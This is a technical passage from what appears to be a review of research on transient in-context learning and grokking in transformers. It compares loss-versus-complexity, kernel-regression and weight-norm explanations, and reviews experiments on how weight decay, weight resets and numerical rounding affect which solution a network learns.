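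### Weighing loss against complexity

The gating model compares solutions only by their loss. Wurgaft and colleagues also considered the complexity of each solution, which explains why a network might prefer one that predicts the training data less well. They trained small transformers on pools of *D* tasks, with *D* between 4 and 4,096, and compared the networks' outputs with those of two ideal predictors: a memorising predictor, which assumes that the input comes from one of the tasks in the pool, and a generalising predictor, which assumes that it could come from any task of the same family.

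| Task | Generalising predictor | Memorising predictor | Average fit of the theory to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws from an urn | Count each type of ball and add one to each count | Average the training urns, weighted by how well each explains the draws | Rank correlation of 0.97 |
| Linear rules with noise | Fit a line to the examples in the input (ridge regression) | Average the training rules, weighted in the same way | *R*² of 0.97 |
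| Labelled items | Copy the labels of similar items in the input | Recall the labels of similar training items | Agreement of 0.92 |

The theory treats the two predictors as rival hypotheses. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of a hypothesis are its odds before any data, multiplied by how much better it explains the data than its rival. Wurgaft and colleagues assumed that networks learn less from each additional training step, as the usual power-law curves of training loss suggest. They also assumed that a predictor becomes exponentially less likely, before any data, as its complexity grows. The logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising after *N* training steps is then

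$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L \;-\; \ln 2\,\big(K_M^{\,\beta}-K_G^{\,\beta}\big)$$

Δ*L* is the generalising predictor's average loss on the training tasks minus the memorising predictor's. *K_M* and *K_G* are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the networks. The theory predicts that the network's output is a mixture of the two predictors, with a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−η)) on the memorising one.

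Early in training, the complexity term outweighs the loss term and the simpler, generalising predictor dominates. The memorising predictor nearly always has the lower loss on the training tasks, so the loss term grows with every step while the complexity term stays the same. When η passes zero, memorising takes over. Setting η to zero gives the time of the crossover:

$$N^{*}=\left[\frac{\ln 2\,\big(K_M^{\,\beta}-K_G^{\,\beta}\big)}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

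If α were 0.5, doubling the complexity term would make the generalising phase last four times as long. A larger pool also tends to make the two predictors more alike, which shrinks Δ*L* and delays the crossover further. If they became nearly identical, the generalising phase could last indefinitely.

### Measuring complexity by compression

The complexity in the formula is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that carries out the predictor. It cannot be calculated exactly, so the researchers estimated it. They wrote each predictor in Python, added any tables of numbers it needed, compressed the result with four standard programs, and took the smallest size. The memorising predictor for urns needs a table of every training urn, so its file grows with the pool, while the generalising predictor needs only the code for counting, which stays the same size.

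Memorising therefore becomes less efficient as the data grows, while the efficiency of generalising stays the same, as in Varma and colleagues' theory of circuit efficiency. They measured the weight norm of trained networks, but this estimate does not involve a network.

The formula closely predicted the networks' outputs with only three constants fitted for each set of 11 training runs. The researchers fitted the constants on 80% of the combinations of pool size and training time and tested the formula on the rest. The predicted share of memorising correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with a direct measure of how close each network was to either predictor. Removing any of the three constants made the predictions clearly worse.

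The networks in the urn experiments had one layer and never formed an induction head, yet they still moved from generalising to memorising. An explanation that depends on parts of an induction head can't account for this shift.

The formula also predicted that the time until memorising takes over would grow faster than in proportion to the size of the pool, and it did. To test larger pools, the researchers trained for 2 million steps with 256 urns and 10 million with 512, gradually reducing the learning rate. Earlier experimenters had often used weight decay instead to make transience appear in a reasonable time. The crossovers for the largest pools departed from the predicted curve. At a constant learning rate, many networks stopped short of full memorisation, and reducing the rate did not help reliably. In the linear-rule task, it worked with a warm-up of 500 steps but failed with 5,000.

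Two adjustments weaken the claim that compressed file size is the right measure of complexity. In three versions of the labelled-item task, the compressed files for the two predictors were about the same size even though the networks clearly tended to memorise small pools, so the researchers multiplied the size of the generalising file by five. Networks with wider feed-forward layers also memorised more, and the formula could match this only with a lower β for each width, so it describes the effect of width but doesn't explain it. The researchers call the assumed link between program length and what is complex for a transformer a crucial limitation.

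### Could weight norm stand in for complexity?

The paper doesn't discuss grokking or weight norm, but the complexity term in its formula would become a difference between squared weight norms if the weights had a Gaussian prior centered at zero. In Bayesian statistics, this prior corresponds to an L2 penalty.

The result would still differ from ordinary weight decay. Most training adds the penalty to the average loss, so minimising *L* + (λ/2)‖θ‖² over *N* examples is the same as minimising *NL* + *N*(λ/2)‖θ‖². The penalty therefore grows in proportion to the evidence and keeps its influence. The complexity term in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula is fixed, so it favours the simpler solution only at first. Long training can thus favour the more complex solution under their theory, whereas under circuit efficiency it settles on whichever solution needs less weight norm to produce the same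 logits.

The two theories agree when both solutions predict the training data equally well. Δ*L* is then zero, and the formula favours the simpler solution at every stage, so it can't produce grokking. In modular addition, memorising many sums is more complex than generalising and predicts the training set no better, so under the formula, the network would generalise from the start. Real networks memorise first because the memorising circuit is quicker to learn, and the formula has no term for learning speed.

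### Generalising as a stage on the way to memorising

Turnbull and Simon argue that, at least for linear rules, the generalising solution is approximately an unfinished version of the memorising one. In all the explanations so far, the network instead moves between two separate solutions.

In their task, each input is a list of *d* numbers, and each answer is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The weights in this sum are the rule, which the learner must infer from *L* worked examples and apply to one new input.

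Most of the theory was about kernel regression rather than neural networks. Kernel regression predicts the answer to a new input by combining the training answers according to a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. Its advantages are that it can't form circuits, since the similarity measure never changes, and that existing theory describes in detail the order in which it learns.

The argument begins with a simple way to recover a rule from examples. Suppose the examples are (1, 3) and (−2, −6), which follow the rule "multiply by 3". Multiplying each input by its answer gives 3 and 12, and dividing their sum, 15, by the sum of the squared inputs, 5, gives 3. If the typical size of the inputs is known, dividing by a constant works nearly as well. The learner can therefore add up the products, scale the sum by a constant, and multiply the result by the new input. Each term in this calculation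 multiplies three numbers (an example's input, its answer and the new input), so the calculation is a polynomial of degree three.

The memorising solution, a weighted average of the rules in the training pool, is more complicated. Turnbull and Simon broke it into polynomial pieces:

- **Degree one.** The learner ignores the examples and applies the average of all the training rules to the new input.
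- **Degree three.** The learner estimates the rule from the examples, in the way described above.
- **Degree five and higher.** The estimate moves towards the nearest rule in the pool. The size of these pieces depends on finer statistics of the pool, such as its skew and its kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme values are.

A Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution is fully described by its average and spread, so it has no finer statistics. The generalising solution assumes that rules come from a Gaussian distribution and therefore consists mostly of the degree-three piece. Dropping the terms above degree three from the memorising solution gives nearly the same function.

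Kernel regression learns the pieces in order of degree. In the theory, each piece has an eigenvalue *m*, which is larger for pieces of lower degree. The learner acquires a fraction *m*/(*m* + τ) of each piece, where τ falls as the number of training examples grows. It learns the degree-three piece with roughly *L*²*d*²/2 examples, which is about 600 in the paper's main illustration (*L* = 7, *d* = 5). The higher-degree pieces take many more examples. With a number of examples between these two, the learner does well on unseen tasks because it hasn't finished learning the training tasks.

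The match is only approximate when the input contains few examples. The degree-three piece captures a fraction *L*/(*L* + *d* + 1) of the generalising solution, or 54% in the main illustration. With 96 examples and *d* = 3, it captures 96%.

Training kernel regression on enough data to show the later stages takes too much memory, so Turnbull and Simon also used networks with a frozen first layer, which approximate it. In one of these networks, with a pool of eight rules, error on unseen tasks fell as the number of training examples grew from about 100,000 to a million. It rose again after about 10 million, as the degree-five piece appeared.

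Another such network, trained on only four rules chosen to have zero mean and equal spread in every direction, generalised almost perfectly and showed no sign of memorising after nearly a billion examples. This suggests a different explanation for why larger pools help, in which a large random pool keeps a network generalising because its statistics are closer to Gaussian, and a small pool can do the same if its rules are well chosen.

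### A test on transformers

Transformers can form circuits, so the theory doesn't automatically apply to them. Turnbull and Simon tested one of its predictions on 12-layer transformers trained with Adam and no weight decay for 300,000 steps. Each network trained on a pool of 256 rules, and the pools had the same average and spread but different higher-order statistics. Turnbull and Simon paired every rule with its exact opposite to remove skew, then adjusted the rules to reduce the kurtosis.

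| Pool of 256 rules | Skew | Size of the kurtosis statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Yes | 5.2 to 5.7 | Generalised first, then was the earliest to memorise |
| Paired, with reduced kurtosis | No | 2.4 | Generalised first, memorised later |
| Paired, with almost no kurtosis | No | 0.002 or less | Generalised throughout the run |

The theory predicts this order. The random pool also has skew, so the clearest comparison is between the two paired pools, which differ mainly in kurtosis. The best possible memorising solution performed almost equally well on unseen tasks for all three pools, so differences between those solutions don't explain the delay.

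This result is some evidence against program length as a measure of complexity. A paired pool should be simpler to describe than a random one of the same size, because a program needs to store only 128 rules and an instruction to reverse them. If program length determined the timing, and memorising gave the same loss advantage for both kinds of pool, transformers should have memorised the paired pools sooner, but they memorised them later. The comparison isn't decisive, because nobody fitted the loss–complexity formula to these runs.

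### Underfitting or overfitting?

Gibson and colleagues describe transience on Markov chains as overfitting, while Turnbull and Simon call it underfitting. Both mean that the memorising solution is best for the training tasks and worse for new ones. The labels differ because "overfitting" refers to the late stage, when the network has fitted the training tasks too closely to handle new ones, and "underfitting" refers to the earlier stage, when it hasn't yet fitted them fully.

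The accounts differ more seriously over very long training. Gibson and colleagues found that the generalising phase, from the appearance of the induction head to its disappearance, lengthened roughly as 1/(*K*₂ − *K*)². Here *K* is the number of chains and *K*₂ is the upper threshold, a storage limit beyond which the network should generalise indefinitely. Kernel regression has no such limit. In the underfitting account, a learner with unlimited training data eventually memorises any finite pool of chains.

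The circuits also look less like unfinished and finished versions of one function. In the Markov-chain networks, the generalising circuit forms abruptly, and the second attention layer switches from matching to averaging when the network moves to memorising. This doesn't refute the underfitting account, which describes the network's outputs and could hold for several mechanisms. But its derivation covers only linear rules with Gaussian inputs, and Turnbull and Simon leave open whether the generalising solution is a simplified version of the memorising one in other tasks.

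In grokking on modular addition, by contrast, the memorising circuit already fits every training sum, so underfitting can't explain why the network later generalises. If the underfitting account is right, the comparison with grokking describes the shape of the curves better than their cause.

Weight norm has a definite role in kernel regression and fits the theory more neatly there than in the other two accounts. A piece with coefficient *v* and eigenvalue *m* adds *v*²/*m* to the squared weight norm, so high-degree pieces add a lot of norm. A solution that stops at degree three always needs less norm than the full memorising one. An L2 penalty of strength λ raises τ, which holds back the high-degree pieces most and should prolong the generalising phase. The main illustration used a small penalty, λ = 0.01. The transformers generalised before they memorised even without weight decay, so that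 order didn't depend on a penalty.

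## Does weight decay decide which solution survives?

A transformer doesn't need weight decay to learn in context before it memorises, but that doesn't settle whether it can still learn in context after a very long run. The most direct evidence comes from Singh and colleagues, who retrained their 12-layer network on labelled characters with L2 penalties of different strengths on almost all the weights. They trained each version from two random starts.

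| Strength of the penalty | In-context test | In-weights test |
|---|---|---|
| None | Accuracy rises, then declines | Accuracy rises very slowly |
| Raised in steps, up to 0.0001 | The decline becomes gentler and finally disappears | In some runs, accuracy rises slightly, then falls |
| Above 0.0001 | Accuracy rises, then declines again | Accuracy never rises above zero |

With mid-range weight decay, in-context learning lasted and in-weights learning became transient. The change to in-weights learning was small, and was visible only after the researchers enlarged the vertical scale of their graph. The penalties that preserved in-context learning left little or no in-weights learning, whereas large language models have both. Singh and colleagues concluded that stopping training at the right moment was the only effective way to get both in one network.

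They described networks trained with weight decay above 0.0001 as over-regularised. Weight decay that is too strong can also prevent grokking. In small networks learning addition modulo 10, *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* found that 20% of runs grokked with no weight decay, 27% at 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and none at 1.

Neither test in the table can detect the hybrid solution, so the networks above 0.0001 may have moved to it or to something cruder. A flat curve on the in-context test also doesn't show that a network would follow the row if the row contradicted a stored label. The swapped-label test measures that.

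### Penalising one part of the network

Singh and colleagues also applied the penalty to one part of the network at a time. In-context learning still faded when they penalised only the attention layers, but it faded much less when they penalised only the feed-forward layers or only the image encoder.

They explained this with earlier research suggesting that transformers store facts mainly in their feed-forward layers. Penalising those layers makes labels harder to store, so in-context learning has less competition. This doesn't directly explain the result for the image encoder, which is separate from those layers. One possible reason is that storing labels demands more of the encoder than copying them does. Recalling a label requires the encoder to give all 20 drawings of a character a similar code that differs from the codes of 1,599 other characters, whereas copying a label only requires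 it to make the query's code more like its match's than like those of the few other characters in the row.

The result for attention agrees with Nguyen and Reddy, whose one-layer network lost in-context learning when they penalised its attention head more heavily than its feed-forward part. They also varied the attention penalty and recorded when accuracy fell back to 90% after reaching 99%. Accuracy fell sooner with stronger penalties. With the weakest ones, the fading took too long to observe, and in some runs in-context learning never developed.

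Singh and colleagues' network lost in-context learning even without weight decay, unlike Nguyen and Reddy's simplified model. Nguyen and Reddy called the earlier results puzzling. They suggested that in larger networks an attention head's output may pass through the feed-forward layers, so weight decay on those layers could slow both memorising and generalising.

### Does in-context learning need less weight norm?

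Singh and colleagues inferred that in-context learning has a lower weight norm than in-weights learning, based on how the networks behaved when the penalty covered all of their weights. They reported no measurement of either norm, and nobody appears to have published one since.

A short calculation shows how a penalty could reverse the outcome. It is an illustration, not a result from any of these papers. Suppose that in-context learning leaves a training loss of *L*_I and needs weights θ_I, while in-weights learning leaves a smaller loss, *L*_W, but needs larger weights, θ_W. In-weights learning has the lower total loss if

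$$L_W+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta_W\rVert^2 \;<\; L_I+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta_I\rVert^2$$

Rearranging gives

$$\lambda \;<\; \frac{2\,(L_I-L_W)}{\lVert\theta_W\rVert^2-\lVert\theta_I\rVert^2}$$

The threshold is twice the difference in loss divided by the difference in squared norm. In a made-up example where in-context learning has a loss of 0.010 and a squared norm of 400, and in-weights learning has a loss of 0.002 and a squared norm of 900, the threshold is 2 × 0.008 / 500 = 0.000032.

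| λ | Total loss, in-context | Total loss, in-weights | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.002 | In-weights |
| 0.00001 | 0.012 | 0.0065 | In-weights |
| 0.000032 | 0.0164 | 0.0164 | Equal |
| 0.0001 | 0.030 | 0.047 | In-context |

The same reasoning may explain why in-context learning fades again under strong penalties. As λ grows, the solution with the lowest total has smaller weights and higher loss, and eventually the weights needed for in-context learning add too much to the total. In the character task, a network could reduce its weight norm by copying one of the two common labels in the row without checking which character it belongs to. It would be right half the time, with a loss of about 0.69. If this needed a squared norm of only 100, it would have a lower total than in-context learning at any λ above about 0.0045. Such a network would score 50% on the in-context test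 and zero on the in-weights test, consistent with the pattern Singh and colleagues saw above 0.0001. It would also get half its training rows wrong, so it could be identified by its training accuracy.

The calculation is also consistent with the experiments on separate layers, because a penalty on one part of the network counts only the norm in that part. Suppose attention accounts for 250 of in-context learning's squared norm of 400 and 150 of in-weights learning's 900. If the penalty covers only attention, in-weights learning has both the lower loss and the smaller penalty, so its total is lower at every λ. If the penalty covers everything except attention, the squared norms are 150 for in-context learning and 750 for in-weights learning, and in-context learning has the lower total above λ = 0.000027. The experiments on separate layers therefore suggest where each solution's norm is concentrated,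 but they can't establish which solution has the lower norm overall.

### Why λ should not matter, and why it might

According to Varma and colleagues' theorem, the strength of weight decay, λ, shouldn't affect which solution survives. But in Singh and colleagues' runs, λ appears to determine which one does.

The theorem assumes that every circuit can produce the same logits on the training examples. In the calculation above, this would make the two losses equal and the threshold zero, so any positive λ would favour the solution with the lower norm. More generally, a circuit that can reproduce another's logits with less weight norm has the lower total loss at any positive λ, so the strength of decay can affect the choice only if the lower-norm circuit can't match the other's logits.

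Copying may be unable to do so because of the imperfect match that Singh and colleagues suggested, in which attention always leaves some weight on the wrong labels. But an imperfect match alone doesn't create a gap in loss. If the head puts 95% of its attention on the right label in every row, larger output weights can make up for the missing 5%, and copying can still produce the same logits as storage. A gap can arise when the quality of the match varies between rows. If a query looks more like a drawing of the wrong character, larger attention weights shift even more attention to the wrong label. With invented numbers, if this happens in one row in a thousand and each mistake has a loss of 10, the average loss is at least 0.01, and greater confidence can't remove it.

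The imperfect match is therefore a plausible source of the gap in loss. This explanation also fits the finding in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* that in-context learning lasts when the matching drawing is identical to the query. λ could then change which circuit survives without contradicting the theorem, because the theorem wouldn't apply to circuits whose logits differ.

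### Or the runs may have been too short

The other explanation is that λ changed the speed of the process but not its final result. Singh and colleagues wrote that regularisation seemed to eliminate the fading "at least on the timescales that we tested", which were at most 50 million steps. After step 4,000, their learning rate also fell with the inverse square root of the step count. By step 50 million it was less than a hundredth of its peak, which would have slowed any gradual decline further.

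A generalising phase can last a very long time without being permanent. In Markov-chain experiments, Gibson and colleagues found that this phase lengthened sharply as the number of training chains approached an upper threshold. A run of fixed length can't distinguish a network just below that threshold from one above it. λ also affects timing in grokking. Nanda and colleagues reported that weaker decay made networks grok later, with times between about 3,000 and 20,000 epochs for λ between 0.3 and 3. (The individual times they list run in the opposite direction, which looks like a slip.)

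Weight decay can also change the speed of learning long after it has ended. *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.4 billion parameters that was trained with decay of λ = 0.15 for the first 44% of its run and none afterwards. When the decay stopped, the model's loss on held-out text was 0.26 higher than that of a model trained without decay. It overtook that model only after 73% of training and finished with a loss about 0.03 lower. At the end, its weights were still only 60–66% as large as the other model's.

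The researchers traced much of the effect to step size. Their training algorithm, Muon, makes updates of roughly constant size, so each step changes smaller weights by a larger proportion. In a 162-million-parameter model, they held the weight norms fixed and replayed only the relative step sizes from the earlier runs. The run that used the step sizes from early decay again finished with the lower loss, by a similar margin. They didn't measure in-context learning, and Singh and colleagues used a different training algorithm. But the experiment shows that changing λ can change the outcome of a fixed-length run by altering how fast the network learns, even if the best final solution stays the same.

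In some of Singh and colleagues' runs, accuracy on the in-weights test rose and then fell, which suggests that the penalty removed associations the network had already stored. If the penalty had only slowed memorisation, accuracy should just have risen more slowly. However, the change was very small, and the test understates how much a network has stored.

The outcome may also depend on whether the network has already learned to copy. In Nguyen and Reddy's simplified model, copying of strength *w* multiplies the pressure to memorise by e^(−*w*), which makes it about 150 times weaker at *w* = 5. A modest weight penalty might then prevent memorisation from starting, even if stored labels would have the lower total loss once fully learned. The threshold compares the total losses of the two learned solutions, but training may never get from one to the other.

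Adding weight decay to a network that has already lost in-context learning could distinguish these explanations. If λ determines the preferred solution, in-context learning should return above some value of λ and stay absent below it. If weight decay only slows or blocks the move to stored labels, in-context learning should not return. Varma and colleagues ran a similar test for grokking by continuing to train grokked networks on less data, but nobody appears to have tried this with weight decay and in-context learning.

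### Resetting weights instead of shrinking them

Anand and colleagues tried weight decay on a stricter form of in-context learning, which they call structural in-context learning. A network has this ability if it can solve a task from the input even when some words have random embeddings that carry no stored information. BERT models lost it during ordinary training.

To study it in a controlled setting, they trained a six-layer network on short sequences such as "dog is happy" or "is happy dog". The network had to determine whether a word was the noun or the adjective, then fill in a pattern that depended on the answer. Of the 10,000 words in its vocabulary, 10% could be either, which slightly favored using the context. Structural in-context learning appeared early and then vanished for every distribution of word frequencies. When a few words made up most of the data, the network also did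 very badly on the rarest words.

Raising weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 had little or no effect on these failures. Anand and colleagues concluded that the regularisation Singh and colleagues had used does not preserve structural in-context learning. But the test was mild. Anand and colleagues used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.00005, so even at λ = 0.1 a weight subject only to decay would shrink by only about a quarter in 60,000 steps. They also used a different form of decay from Singh and colleagues, who trained with Adam and added the penalty to the loss.

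Resetting the embeddings worked much better. Active forgetting, a technique from earlier work on multilingual models, replaces all the embeddings with new random values, here every 1,000 steps. The network can't rely on information stored in embeddings that will soon be replaced, so it learns to use the context. Accuracy on words with random embeddings became nearly perfect for every distribution of word frequencies, but the network no longer memorised anything about individual words.

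To get both abilities, Anand and colleagues stopped the resets after an initial period and then trained normally, a method they called temporary forgetting. The network then stored information about common words and used the context for rare and unseen ones. The method also worked on a version of the labelled-item task that used tokens instead of drawings. Resets every 1,000 steps for the first 8,000 steps preserved structural in-context learning, and the network still achieved about 90% of the in-weights learning for common items.

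A variant also worked on GPT-2 large, a pretrained language model. During 2,000 steps of further training on Wikipedia text, the researchers gave about 10% of the tokens random embeddings at each step, then restored the original embeddings. They tested the model on arguments of the form "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are", where Z is the correct ending. With an unseen token for X, accuracy rose from 2% to 92.7%. With ordinary letters, it barely changed, from 93.3% to 92.3%. Further training on the same text without the random embeddings left accuracy on unseen tokens well below chance.

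These methods change what the weights contain instead of penalising their size. In ordinary training, the embeddings of nouns and adjectives move into separate groups, far from their random starting values, so the rest of the network stops receiving inputs that resemble random embeddings. Resets keep supplying such inputs. Penalising the image encoder in Singh and colleagues' network may have worked partly for a similar reason, since the encoder produces that network's first representation of each character. Both results suggest that where an intervention is applied matters at least as much as the total weight norm.

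### What language-model training shows

Developers usually train language models with some weight decay. Chinchilla's developers found that decay improved the performance of their 70-billion-parameter model only in the later stages of training. Singh and colleagues suggested that in-context learning might fade during those stages without decay, but they had no direct evidence for this.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the closest experiment in *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*. They trained models with 162 million parameters on 40 billion tokens of text and tested whether the models could copy from their input. Each test contained 50 different sequences of random tokens, followed by the beginning of one of them, which the model had to complete. The training loss levelled off after about 5 billion tokens, but copying remained poor until 10 billion and improved sharply at 15 billion.

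Training with λ = 0.1 raised the final copying accuracy. So did switching off a random 10% of attention links during training, which also brought the improvement forward to 10 billion tokens. These results fit the idea that regularisation helps a network learn from its input, but copying appeared late and didn't fade. Lv and colleagues noted that their models were too small for strong in-context learning and that they hadn't tested it.

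In-context learning also shows little sign of fading in larger models. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) examined publicly released versions of the OLMo-2 language models, saved throughout training. The 7-billion-parameter model could retrieve the right label from examples in its input by 630 billion tokens, and still could at 3.9 trillion, though its average margin in favour of the right label fell slightly, from 0.86 to 0.72. The 1-billion-parameter model never learned the task.

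*From Copying to Composition* (2026) studied the same 7-billion-parameter model with a different in-context test. At 3.9 trillion tokens, the model ranked the correct answer first on 53% of prompts. The released version, which had trained further on a different mixture of data, did so on 69%. Either the extra training or the change of data could have caused the gain, since they happened together.

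These models each followed a single training recipe, so they can't show whether in-context learning lasted because of weight decay or for other reasons, such as the variety of the text or the length of training. The form of weight decay may matter less in these models than in small networks. *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2023) found that an L2 penalty and decoupled decay had the same effect in a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2.

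In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied λ systematically in language models with up to 4 billion parameters, but to study fine-tuning on new tasks. With 20 training tokens per parameter, λ = 1 gave the best results after fine-tuning. With 140, the best value was 0.3, although the default of 0.1 gave the lowest validation loss before fine-tuning. Validation loss was therefore a poor guide to performance after fine-tuning, much as training loss can keep falling while in-context learning fades.

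But fine-tuning changes the weights, so these results measure how well the models learn in their weights. Nobody appears to have varied λ in a language model and tracked its in-context learning through a long training run. The models that Han and colleagues trained to 140 tokens per parameter would be good candidates for this test, because Singh and colleagues expected in-context learning to be most at risk in models overtrained this way.

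## Is weight norm the right measure of a solution's cost?

Both the circuit-efficiency theory and Singh and colleagues' explanation of their penalised runs treat weight norm as the cost of a solution. In an earlier paper, *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) instead considered the norm of the whole network, and argued that grokking happens when the weights start out too large for the network to generalise.

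### Starting with weights that are too large

Omnigrok measured how well a network can do at each weight norm by rescaling the weights to a fixed norm after every training step, and repeating this for many norms. Plotted against the norm, the training loss was L-shaped, high when the weights were too small to fit the data and close to zero above a certain norm. The test loss was U-shaped, with its lowest values in a middle range.

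A network that starts far above the middle range soon fits the training examples without moving far from its starting weights. The training loss then has almost no gradient, so only weight decay still moves the weights, and it shrinks them by a constant fraction per step. Getting from a starting norm *W*₀ down to a norm *W_c* at which the network generalises takes about

$$t \approx \frac{\ln(W_0/W_c)}{\eta\lambda}$$

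steps. At a learning rate of 0.0003, halving the norm takes about 2,300 steps with λ = 1 and 77,000 with λ = 0.03.

Liu and colleagues first tested this on a small network trained on 100 examples to imitate another network. When its initial weights had twice the usual norm, it failed to generalise without weight decay, generalised late with a weight decay of λ = 0.03, and generalised much sooner with λ = 1. With half the usual norm, it generalised quickly at all three settings.

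They then produced grokking in ordinary tasks by enlarging the initial weights. An image classifier trained on only 1,000 handwritten digits grokked. A network that classified film reviews, starting at six times the usual norm, fitted its training reviews within 100 steps and began to generalise after about 1,000. A network that predicted a property of molecules started at three times the usual norm, and its test loss fell sharply after about 10,000 steps. Because this happened without weight decay, the researchers took it as a sign of implicit regularisation, a tendency of training to favour some solutions without an explicit penalty.

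Networks grok modular addition from ordinary starting weights, so this case needs a further explanation. In addition modulo 113, the weight norm rose while the network memorised, then fell below its starting value as the network generalised. Liu and colleagues argued that a network with random internal codes for the numbers has to learn every pair separately, while one with orderly codes has far less to learn and can use smaller weights. A starting norm that suits the random codes would then be too large for the orderly ones. When they held a transformer's norm at 0.8 times its usual starting value throughout training, training and test accuracy rose almost together.

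### Does a network need a particular norm to generalise?

Circuit efficiency compares the norms that two circuits inside one network need to produce the same logits, while *Omnigrok* considers only the norm of the whole network. According to Liu and colleagues, the network generalises because its norm falls, whereas Varma and colleagues argue that the norm falls because a circuit that needs less norm replaces one that needs more. Varma and colleagues accepted the results of the experiments with enlarged weights, and suggested that a large starting norm makes the generalising circuit slow to learn. They thought that something else slows its learning in modular addition.

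In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested the idea of a suitable range by controlling the norm directly. Their main network had two layers and learned addition modulo 59 from 40% of the sums, with λ = 1. In normal training, it grokked when its norm had fallen to about 55, a value that varied by only 1–2% when they changed the share of sums in the training set. They then trained the network again and, once it had memorised the training sums, rescaled its weights at every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of that value.

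| Norm, relative to its usual value at grokking | Two-layer network: median steps to grok | One-layer attention network without normalisation: median steps to grok |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 718 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 6,608 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 73,966 |

The networks grokked at every norm in the table, so 55 was not a threshold, but the time to grok grew roughly exponentially with the norm. At 1.30 times the usual norm, the two-layer network took about 28,000 steps to grok, and none of the 16 runs grokked before step 20,000. A shorter experiment would therefore have made it look as if a large norm prevents grokking.

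Rescaling the weights only once had little effect, because the norm soon returned to its usual course. Starting with small weights and then training normally didn't speed up grokking either, which supports Varma and colleagues' view that the starting norm doesn't cause the delay in grokking on modular addition.

These results are compatible with the circuit-efficiency explanation. Even when the total norm is fixed, a more efficient circuit produces larger logits for the same norm, so the network can lower its loss by switching to that circuit. But Truong and colleagues didn't measure the two circuits separately, and they didn't explain why the delay grows exponentially.

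### Grokking without weight decay

Networks can grok without weight decay, and their weight norm often rises as they grok. The best-known run by Power and colleagues used no weight decay. Gromov trained two-layer networks with plain gradient descent, and their weight norms began to grow just as grokking started. Regularisation and more elaborate training algorithms generally made these networks grok sooner and with less data. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) lists further cases of a rising norm, including modular addition in a 2023 paper by Kumar and colleagues and handwritten digits in a 2024 paper by Golechha.

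*Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) points out that many of these experiments used squared error instead of cross-entropy. Squared error compares each logit with a fixed target, so overshooting the target increases the loss. Cross-entropy has no fixed target for the logits, so the weights can keep growing without the network learning anything new.

In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) found grokking without weight decay under cross-entropy as well. They trained a two-layer transformer on modular division with Adam. Training accuracy was high by about step 300, but accuracy on held-out equations began to improve only after 100,000 steps. In between, the norm of the last layer alternated between rapid growth and plateaus. Each change from growth to plateau came with a spike in the training loss, which they named a slingshot. Test accuracy usually jumped at these points.

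To see whether the spikes mattered, they raised ε, the small constant that prevents division by zero in Adam. Larger values produced fewer spikes and later grokking. At ε = 0.00001, the spikes disappeared and the network showed no sign of generalising after 500,000 steps.

Grokking does not require slingshots. Many of the one-layer transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained with weight decay grokked without them. Gromov's networks grokked under plain gradient descent, where Thilak and colleagues found no slingshots. Nanda and colleagues speculated that slingshots act as implicit regularisation when there is no weight decay.

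### When the loss rounds to zero

Later work traced the spikes to computer arithmetic. Let *m* be the margin, which measures how far the correct logit is above all the others combined. The cross-entropy loss on an example is then

$$L = \ln\left(1+e^{-m}\right)$$

Most training uses 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. Once *m* passes about 16.6, the computer rounds 1 + e^(−*m*) to exactly 1. The loss and the gradient that raises the correct logit both become zero, but small gradients on the wrong answers remain.

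*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* showed that this can stop a network from generalising. Without weight decay, networks trained on a moderate share of the modular addition table began to generalise, then stopped when the rounding set in. They stopped sooner with 16-bit numbers and later with 64-bit numbers. When the exponential in the softmax was replaced with a function that grows much more slowly, networks trained on 40% of the table grokked without weight decay, while their norm rose substantially.

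This experiment changed the loss function as well as the arithmetic. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) changed only the arithmetic, computing the usual loss in a way that avoids the rounding, and the slingshots disappeared. In the paper's explanation, Adam's running average of squared gradients shrinks while the gradients are near zero. When a few examples drop back below the limit, their gradients return, and Adam divides them by a tiny number and takes a huge step.

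With λ = 1, on addition modulo 31, the corrected loss raised average final test accuracy from 94% to 100%, and the network grokked faster in all five random starts. Without weight decay, on the task *a*² + *b*² modulo 97, the network trained with the standard loss reached 61% test accuracy before a spike cut it to 23%. With the corrected loss, accuracy kept rising to 85%.

These results weaken one argument for weight decay. When a network fails to grok without it, rounding may have stopped training before the network could generalise, so the failure doesn't show that only weight decay can favour the generalising circuit. However, rounding doesn't explain ungrokking, which Varma and colleagues observed in networks trained with weight decay.

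### How training can favour small weights without a penalty

Varma and colleagues suggested that grokking can happen without weight decay because gradient descent may itself tend toward low-norm solutions. A small example, not from their paper, shows how this could work.

Suppose a linear classifier has 100 training examples, all with the answer "yes". The examples all share one feature, and each also has a private feature that no other example has. The classifier can give every example a score of 1 by putting a weight of 1 on the shared feature, which gives a norm of 1. It can also do so by putting a weight of 1 on each of the 100 private features, which gives a norm of 10. Using the private features amounts to memorisation, because they don't help with new examples.

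If all the weights start at zero, gradient descent favours the shared feature even without weight decay. All 100 examples push up its weight, while only one example pushes up each private weight, so the shared weight is always 100 times as large as any private one.

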